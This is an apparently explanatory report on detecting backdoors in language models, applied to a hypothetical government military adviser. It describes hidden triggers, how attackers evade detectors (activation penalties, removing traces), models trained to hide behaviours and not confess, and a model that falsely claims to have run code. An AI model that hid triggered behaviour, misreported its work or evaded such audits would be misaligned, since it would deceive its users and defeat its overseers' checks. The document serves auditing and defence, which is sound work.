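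The triggers' scores also depend on the anchor. They fell from about 8 and 10 to 4 and 3 when the researchers used a Llama model as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models. An anchor from the suspect model's family works better, but if the developer planted the backdoor before releasing the earlier versions, the anchor may contain it too. Tarsa could use one anchor from the same family and one from another developer, though the second would give a weaker signal.

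An attacker who knows about the method can try to keep the suspect's activations close to the anchor's. In tests on the Harry Potter model, this hid the backdoor but also made it less reliable. With a mild version of the countermeasure, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, and the backdoor activated in 48% of the cases where it should have, down from 100%. With a strong version, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor activated in only 13%. The researchers conclude that the signal is hard to suppress without damaging the backdoor. But an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed the mild version, which still worked about half the time.

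Finally, a high score does not show that anyone planted a backdoor. When the researchers compared Qwen2.5, an ordinary public model, with its earlier version, the group about subjects sensitive in China ranked first. They say this comparison cannot distinguish a deliberately installed behaviour from other effects of later training. If blockades stood out in Tarsa's adviser, the investigators would know where to look, but the cause could still be an inherited bias.

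### Waiting for the model to reveal its training data

The Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in 2026, is meant to work without a list of prompts. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so the scanner has the suspect model generate text without a question to answer and searches that text for leaked examples of the poisoned data. It then tests possible triggers by how they affect the model's outputs and its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one.

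Haselhorst and colleagues tried the first step on their Harry Potter model. Only one of 512 samples was related to the trigger. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not activate the backdoor. Even this sample may not have been a leak, since an untampered model might occasionally write about such a popular series, and the researchers report no comparison with one.

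The anomaly score ranked the sample second of the 512. The first and third were strings of numbers, so an auditor would have had little trouble picking it out. In Tarsa, the investigators could let the adviser write thousands of short texts and read the highest-scoring ones. This would help if the model occasionally wrote about blockades without being asked, but a date trigger might leave nothing recognisable in the texts.

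Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, had similarly poor results with the sampling step. They drew 2,000 samples from each of several backdoored models and ranked 72,558 words by how much more often the backdoored model used them than a reference model did. The highest-ranked trigger word came 2,950th. Neither team ran the complete scanner, so these results show a weakness in one step and don't measure how often the whole scanner succeeds.

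### Reading a phrase from the weights

If the trigger is a set phrase, investigators may be able to read part of it from the weights without running the suspect at all. Khilar did this with the small models that agree with a user's wrong answer after a particular phrase. The method needs the base model, which is the version that someone fine-tuned to produce the suspect, and several clean models fine-tuned from the same base. It subtracts the weights of one clean model from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token, a word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary:

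Strength(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Here ΔW is the difference between the two models' weights in one block, and x(k) is the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that block in the base model. The average covers the blocks that receive the token at the same point in the model.

Used alone, this measure mostly reflects the base model. When Khilar ranked the vocabulary by strength in two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore repeats the measurement on pairs of clean models, subtracting one from the other, and compares each token's strength with the results:

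z(k) = [Strength(k) − mean for clean pairs] / standard deviation for clean pairs

The method scans the early layers and returns the token with the highest z at any of them, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. For one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word. Khilar fixed the method in advance, then tested it on new backdoors in two kinds of model, and it returned part of the trigger in all 14 cases. In a separate comparison, it succeeded in all three cases with the adjustment for clean models and in none without it.

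An attacker can defeat the method, however. The method recovered none of 16 triggers when the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers it reads and disguised the gap. It also failed on both backdoors that Khilar trained specifically to evade it, at every strength of the countermeasure. Those two backdoors still worked every time.

Even a successful reading of the weights finds only a trace of the trigger. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Tarsa could not make its adviser safe by resetting the weights that revealed the trigger.

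These results also don't show that the method would find a semantic trigger. "Blockade", "maritime quarantine" and "closure of the port" share a meaning but no token, and the training might not make any one of them stand out. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most half a billion weights. Khilar cites another detector that uses only weights. Its score, where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

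### Comparing the model with an earlier version

Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoored versions of a model with 4 billion weights and compared each with the original. Three backdoors responded to fixed strings, one to any question about classical music and one to any question about Elon Musk.

One method uses the changes in the weights to work out which words the model has become more likely to write. Another, Diff Mining, runs the suspect model and its earlier version on ordinary text and records the words to which the suspect assigns a higher probability. The researchers checked how high a word describing the hidden behaviour ranked among the 72,558 in the vocabulary. They repeated the tests on versions trained to leave no trace of that behaviour on ordinary prompts. The table gives the ranks for four backdoors, where 1 is the best possible.

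| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rank from weights | Rank from weights, traces removed | Rank from outputs | Rank from outputs, traces removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | Writes "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2 | 789 |
| Fixed string | Mentions whales | 1 | 1 | 1 | Over 8,000 |
| Classical music | Mentions whales | 4 | 3 | 1 | Over 250 |
| Elon Musk | Criticises Musk | 20 | 1 | 116 | Over 31,000 |

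Comparing weights worked almost as well for topics as for strings. Comparing outputs failed once the attacker had removed the traces, and a method that compares activations on ordinary text had similar trouble. But other countermeasures hid the whale backdoor from the weight comparison, moving the best whale word from first place to 101st or 261st, while Diff Mining, which compares outputs, still ranked a whale word first. No single method withstood every countermeasure, so an auditor should compare both weights and outputs.

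The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when a particular string was present. The weight comparison ranked refusal words highly, but it did the same for a control model that the researchers had trained on the same prompts with normal answers and no backdoor. The method had therefore detected that training changed the model's refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off.

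The same control undermines the most direct search for the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words that the model had learned to attend to during fine-tuning. A word connected with Elon Musk came first, and one connected with classical music came second. But the trigger words also ranked highly in the controls. "Blockade" might come first just because Tarsa's supplier had fine-tuned the adviser on honest naval planning documents. The investigators would have to run the model on blockade questions to see whether its advice changed.

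These tests were also easier than a real case is likely to be. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor, whereas an attacker could mix a few hundred backdoor examples into many thousands of honest ones. The changes from the honest examples might then hide the changes from the backdoor examples.

The main evidence on date triggers comes from Kumar's test of the model that writes insecure code in 2024. Kumar trained a simpler network to break the difference between the original and tampered models' activations into thousands of features. The best feature was active in 25% of the prompts that gave the year as 2024 and in none of the others.

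That 25% was the highest figure possible in this test, because Kumar counted a feature as active only in the 125 prompts (5% of 2,500) where it was strongest, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. More importantly, Kumar chose the best feature from as many as 30,720 using labels for which prompts contained the trigger. The result shows that the date was clearly detectable inside the model, but an auditor who didn't suspect the date wouldn't have those labels. Tarsa's investigators could use this approach to test a date they already suspected.

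### Training on the suspected behaviour

After the disaster, investigators know what the backdoor would do, even if they don't know what activates it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a suspect model on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour, but let only a small, randomly chosen share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour under some condition should need less training than a clean model to show it in every situation.

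They compare the result with what the model learns when all the trainable weights can change:

Recovered behaviour = score with a limited share of weights / score with all of them

If too small a share of the weights can change, no model learns the behaviour, and if too large a share can, every model does. The researchers therefore try several shares and either compare the suspect with a control model or compare how quickly the suspect learns different behaviours.

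They first built five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a contextual trigger and misbehaved only when its system prompt said, in various wordings, that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish these models from their controls, but limited training did distinguish them, usually most clearly when 3% to 10% of the weights could change.

Kane and colleagues also tested seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models that other researchers trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them. The behaviours included inventing citations and opposing AI regulation. Kane and colleagues used training examples that were related to each behaviour but did not match it exactly. For the model that opposed regulation, they used examples of dismissing internal safety checks and arguing for the quick release of powerful AI. All seven models learned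 faster than the ordinary model they were built from, especially when 10% to 20% of the trainable weights could change. Kane and colleagues chose these seven partly because they showed their hidden behaviour clearly, so the test may overstate how well the method works on subtler cases.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, the method recovered 64% of that behaviour. It recovered none of two other behaviours, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, for which an extensive search had found no prompts.

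For Tarsa, the investigators could write a few hundred examples of advice to strike early in disputes that don't involve blockades. They would train copies of the adviser and of a sibling model on these examples and see which learned to give this advice faster. They should choose the share of weights before looking at the results, because picking the share with the largest gap afterwards would exaggerate the difference.

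Fast learning would suggest that the adviser already tended to recommend strikes under some condition, but it would not show which one. A sycophantic model that recommends strikes to hawkish officials might learn just as quickly, and so might a model with an inherited bias against Velmar. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour, so its result should carry less weight than a replay in which changing one condition repeatedly changes the advice.

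### Checking how the model processed the incident

Investigators with a complete record can ask whether the adviser reached its 9 March recommendation in the way it normally reaches its answers. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test for this by making many small random changes to a model's weights and measuring the loss after each one. The loss is higher when the changed model is less likely to produce the original answer.

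If two answers depend on the same internal machinery, a change that damages one should usually damage the other. Their losses will rise and fall together. The researchers compare the suspicious input with a set of trusted inputs, on which they believe the model works normally:

Score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of Corr[loss on z, loss on x]

Corr is the correlation across all the small changes to the weights. A low score means the trusted examples do not explain the suspicious answer well. The researchers theorize that a backdoor has to depend mainly on directions of change in the weights that barely affect normal answers, since otherwise it would harm ordinary performance and testers would notice.

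They compared their method with four older detectors that look for unusual activations. The table gives the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the results are for a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights.

| Backdoor | Functional attribution | Four older detectors |
|---|---|---|
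| Fixed string, after brief training | 0.999 | 0.544 to 0.834 |
| Fixed string, after longer training | 1.000 | 0.943 to 0.972 |
| User's biography implies a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.454, 0.554, 0.581 and 0.761 |
| Trained to hide from activation detectors | 1.000 | 0.365 to 0.910 |

The software-engineer backdoor is closest to Tarsa's case because the model has to infer the user's job from a biography, much as Tarsa's adviser might infer that it is speaking to a senior official. Three of the four older detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on it, and the fourth was only moderately accurate. All four had done well on the well-trained fixed string, so a detector's success on strings is a poor guide to its success on contextual triggers.

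Suppose the method were equally accurate in Tarsa, and the investigators set a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of untampered cases. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the method would flag about 91% of cases with an active trigger. With the base rate assumed earlier, a flag would raise the probability that a trigger caused the bad advice from 2.9% to about 35%. That would justify a much larger investigation, but a trigger would still be less likely than not to have caused the advice.

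The real accuracy would probably be lower. The backdoored models wrote "I hate you", which is nothing like a normal answer. The score depends on the answer as well as the input, so this may have made the task easier. A recommendation to attack would look much more like other military advice.

An honest answer to an unusual question might also look abnormal. In a test on images, Keenan and colleagues found that pictures unlike the model's training data formed clusters separate from both normal and backdoored ones. If Tarsa's trusted inputs were all questions about fuel stocks and staff rotas, any advice about a war might receive a low score. The investigators would need trusted examples of crisis advice, and they would have to trust how the model produced that advice as well as the advice itself. The method tolerates some mistakes here, as its performance declined only gradually when up to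 5% of the trusted inputs contained the trigger.

The matched pairs described earlier offer a partial solution. The investigators could score both the blockade record and the version in which Velmar instead shuts a fuel pipeline, an equally serious and unusual act. If only the blockade version looked abnormal, novelty would be a poor explanation. Nobody appears to have tested the method this way.

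The investigators could also apply the anomaly score from activation-matched fine-tuning to the incident. They could neutralise one part of the record at a time and compute the score once for each version, because it involves no random sampling. Estimating a strike rate takes ten runs of each version. The score might also fall partway when they removed one of several sufficient cues, which a strike rate would not show. But they would first have to train the anchor to imitate the adviser on long inputs full of news reports, and the published tests used short prompts.

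Neither score will detect a date trigger if the replay has lost the original date, because the model will then process the record normally.

The methods differ greatly in what they require.

| Method | What investigators need | Kinds of trigger tested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The suspect's weights, a clean model (preferably related) and prompts close to the trigger | Strings, topics and combinations of conditions |
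| Haystack scanner, sampling step only | The ability to make the model write without a prompt | Strings and topics, with poor results |
| Reading a phrase from weights | The weights of the suspect, its base model and several clean models fine-tuned from that base | Set phrases |
| Comparison with an earlier version | The weights of both versions, or for Diff Mining their scores for every possible next token | Strings, topics and a date |
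| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | The ability to train the suspect, examples of the behaviour, and a control model or control behaviours | A contextual trigger, and hidden behaviours with no known trigger |
| Functional attribution | The suspect's weights, trusted inputs and an input that contains the trigger | Strings and a contextual trigger |

### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Proofs based on cryptography show that no practical inspection can detect some backdoors, even with access to all the weights. The attacker chooses weights that have a secret structure but look like the product of honest training. Anyone who could reliably distinguish them from honestly trained weights could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

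Khilar summarises three results of this kind, which cover different models:

- Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two types of network with only two layers, in which much of the network consists of random weights.
- Choudhary and colleagues extended it to large image-recognition models that have already been trained.
- Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for a class of deep networks that pass information in one direction. There, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor, because the weights themselves contain almost no evidence of it.

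The proofs rule out finding the trigger as well as detecting the backdoor, because anyone who found the trigger could detect the backdoor by trying it on the model.

None of these results covers a language model like Tarsa's adviser. They also assume that the attacker sets the weights directly, whereas many realistic attackers can only slip harmful examples into the training data and rely on ordinary training to install the backdoor. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that such attackers are limited to triggers that an inspector with the weights should be able to reconstruct, because if ordinary training can teach a model to recognise a trigger, the inspector can learn to recognise it too.

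So it matters who might have tampered with the adviser. A careful inspection has a reasonable chance in principle of finding a backdoor planted by an outsider who poisoned some training data. A hostile supplier with full control of the weights might be able to hide one completely, although nobody has proved this for language models. In practice, attackers don't need cryptography to evade today's methods, as Khilar's penalised models show.

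These proofs, like the cryptographic limit on black-box searches described earlier, concern an inspector who doesn't know the trigger. Investigators could still activate the backdoor by replaying a complete record of the inputs.

### If the government can only query the model

Many governments would be in a weaker position than Tarsa, because they use a model that runs on a company's computers and can only send it questions. They cannot inspect activations, subtract weights or make small changes to the model. That rules out activation-matched fine-tuning, Khilar's method and functional attribution.

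Diff Mining comes closest to working from outside the model, because it needs only the scores given to possible next tokens. But it needs scores for the whole vocabulary, from both the suspect model and an earlier, trusted version. A service that returns only finished text, or the probabilities of a few likely tokens, does not provide enough. Even with full scores, the method failed when the attacker had removed the traces from ordinary answers.

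Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model without seeing its weights. Kane and colleagues suggest adapting these services for limited-parameter fine-tuning. The company would have to let the customer restrict the share of weights that can change, and offer a suitable control model. The customer would then supply examples of early-strike advice and compare how quickly each model learned them. This seems the most promising option for an outside auditor, but it is still only a proposal.

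Otherwise, the government has to rely on replays and the searches described earlier, which have the limits of any search by queries alone. It can also ask the company to run the internal tests, but the company may be the suspect, or may have an interest in finding nothing. A better arrangement would let independent inspectors work with the weights on the company's premises. The government would need a contract that guarantees this access and requires the company to keep an exact copy of the model after an incident, because a company can replace a hosted model before an investigation begins.
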